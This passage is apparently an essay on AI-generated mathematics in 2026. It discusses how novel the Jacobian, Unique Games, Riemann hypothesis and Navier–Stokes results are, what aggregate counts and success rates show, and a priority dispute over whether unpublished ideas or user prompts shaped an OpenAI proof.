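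This measure helps explain why a proof that is easy to trace to earlier work can still be a major achievement. Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. According to him, nobody intervened once the model had the problem, and the published extracts from its reasoning include the conclusion that "Number fields deserve a closer look." People later used another AI tool to improve the write-up.

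### Jacobian, Unique Games and Riemann

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that move every point in space according to polynomial formulas. One example sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). It never changes areas, and subtracting *y*² undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how a map changes area or volume. The conjecture says that if this determinant is a constant other than zero, another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample in three dimensions that Claude Fable 5 had helped to find. This map sends different points to the same place, so no map can undo it.

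Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to come from brute force. The answer is clearly new, since a formula of this kind would have settled the conjecture if it had been published earlier, but the formula alone gives little evidence of how new the method was. Adamczewski and Bloom add that the people behind such results have not published their prompts, so their own insight may have guided the search to an unknown degree. Liu notes that experts care most about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

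A stronger case for a new method is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture is about networks of variables in which each rule links two variables, and the value of one fixes the value of the other. It says that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which almost all the rules can hold at once from networks in which almost none can. This means that no efficient program can do it if, as most experts believe, some problems with quickly checkable answers have no fast general solution. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof invents a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Her judgment is better evidence of novelty than an unsuccessful keyword search, because she would probably recognize a known idea even if it were reworded.

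The proof was part of a larger release. Jiang and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and selected output for a catalogue of 372 families of results. The company named no human authors, but its staff chose the problems and decided which results to publish.

Human guidance was more explicit in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers) that Alpöge released on 20 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore joint work by a person and a model, and the final result doesn't show which of them supplied the decisive ideas.

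The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note. The Lean community confirmed the next day that it was correct. Comparing its method with earlier work is much slower, because people first have to extract the ideas from the code. A version with 76,000 lines followed within days, which should make the comparison easier. Tao had warned in August, in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), that a major result could have a verified proof that nobody understands well enough to explain.

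### What the totals add

These results were part of a wider wave of AI results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during that wave. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't show the advantage that Gowers suspected AI might have on problems like the unit distance conjecture.

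A problem's fame also affects how confident we can be, after a failed search, that no earlier solution exists. Suppose that half of all obscure problems listed as open have a forgotten solution, and that a search finds 80% of such solutions. After a search finds nothing, the chance that one exists is still 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. If only 1% of famous problems have a forgotten solution, the chance after the same failed search is about 0.2%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why an overlooked solution was a serious possibility for problem 397 and is very unlikely for the Riemann hypothesis.

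The totals are less useful for judging how reliably a model solves such problems. Tao complains that developers announce successes and not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the cost, the human help and the amount of related literature. To measure success rates, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting open Erdős problems and gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the others solved none. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, which is harder than finding an argument, and the budget was far smaller than OpenAI's for its largest projects.

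### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

Searching the literature can't settle a dispute about ideas that nobody had published. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours and exchanged about 2.7 million messages. At about the same time, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working with Alpöge on closely related questions, announced a result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

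Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the release, which raised the question of whether his prompts could have reached the model. OpenAI says the prompts could not have influenced the model. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports both accounts.

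Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's statement about the prompts because they lack dated records of which user data entered which stage of training, and of when the company fixed the parameters of the model that produced the proof. Buckmaster's prompts could not have been a source if they entered no training run and the agents had no access to stored conversations. If the prompts did enter training, researchers would still have to retrain the model without them, or at least estimate their influence, to determine whether the proof depended on them.

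Even complete training records would not settle Buckmaster's main complaint, because people can also pass on an idea. If someone at OpenAI had heard which approach looked promising and directed the agents towards it, the training data would not show it. In Gowers's terms, a hint of a few words could have spared the agents much of the search. Checking this would require the instructions people gave the agents and the messages the agents wrote before settling on the method.

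In August, OpenAI had released its Astra model's solutions to ten open problems, which led to a complaint similar to the one in the Navier–Stokes case. According to Liu, some specialists suspected that the solutions drew on central ideas from their own unpublished work. Mathematicians now routinely discuss unfinished proofs with AI systems, so the text most relevant to a new result may be in a developer's records but not in the literature.
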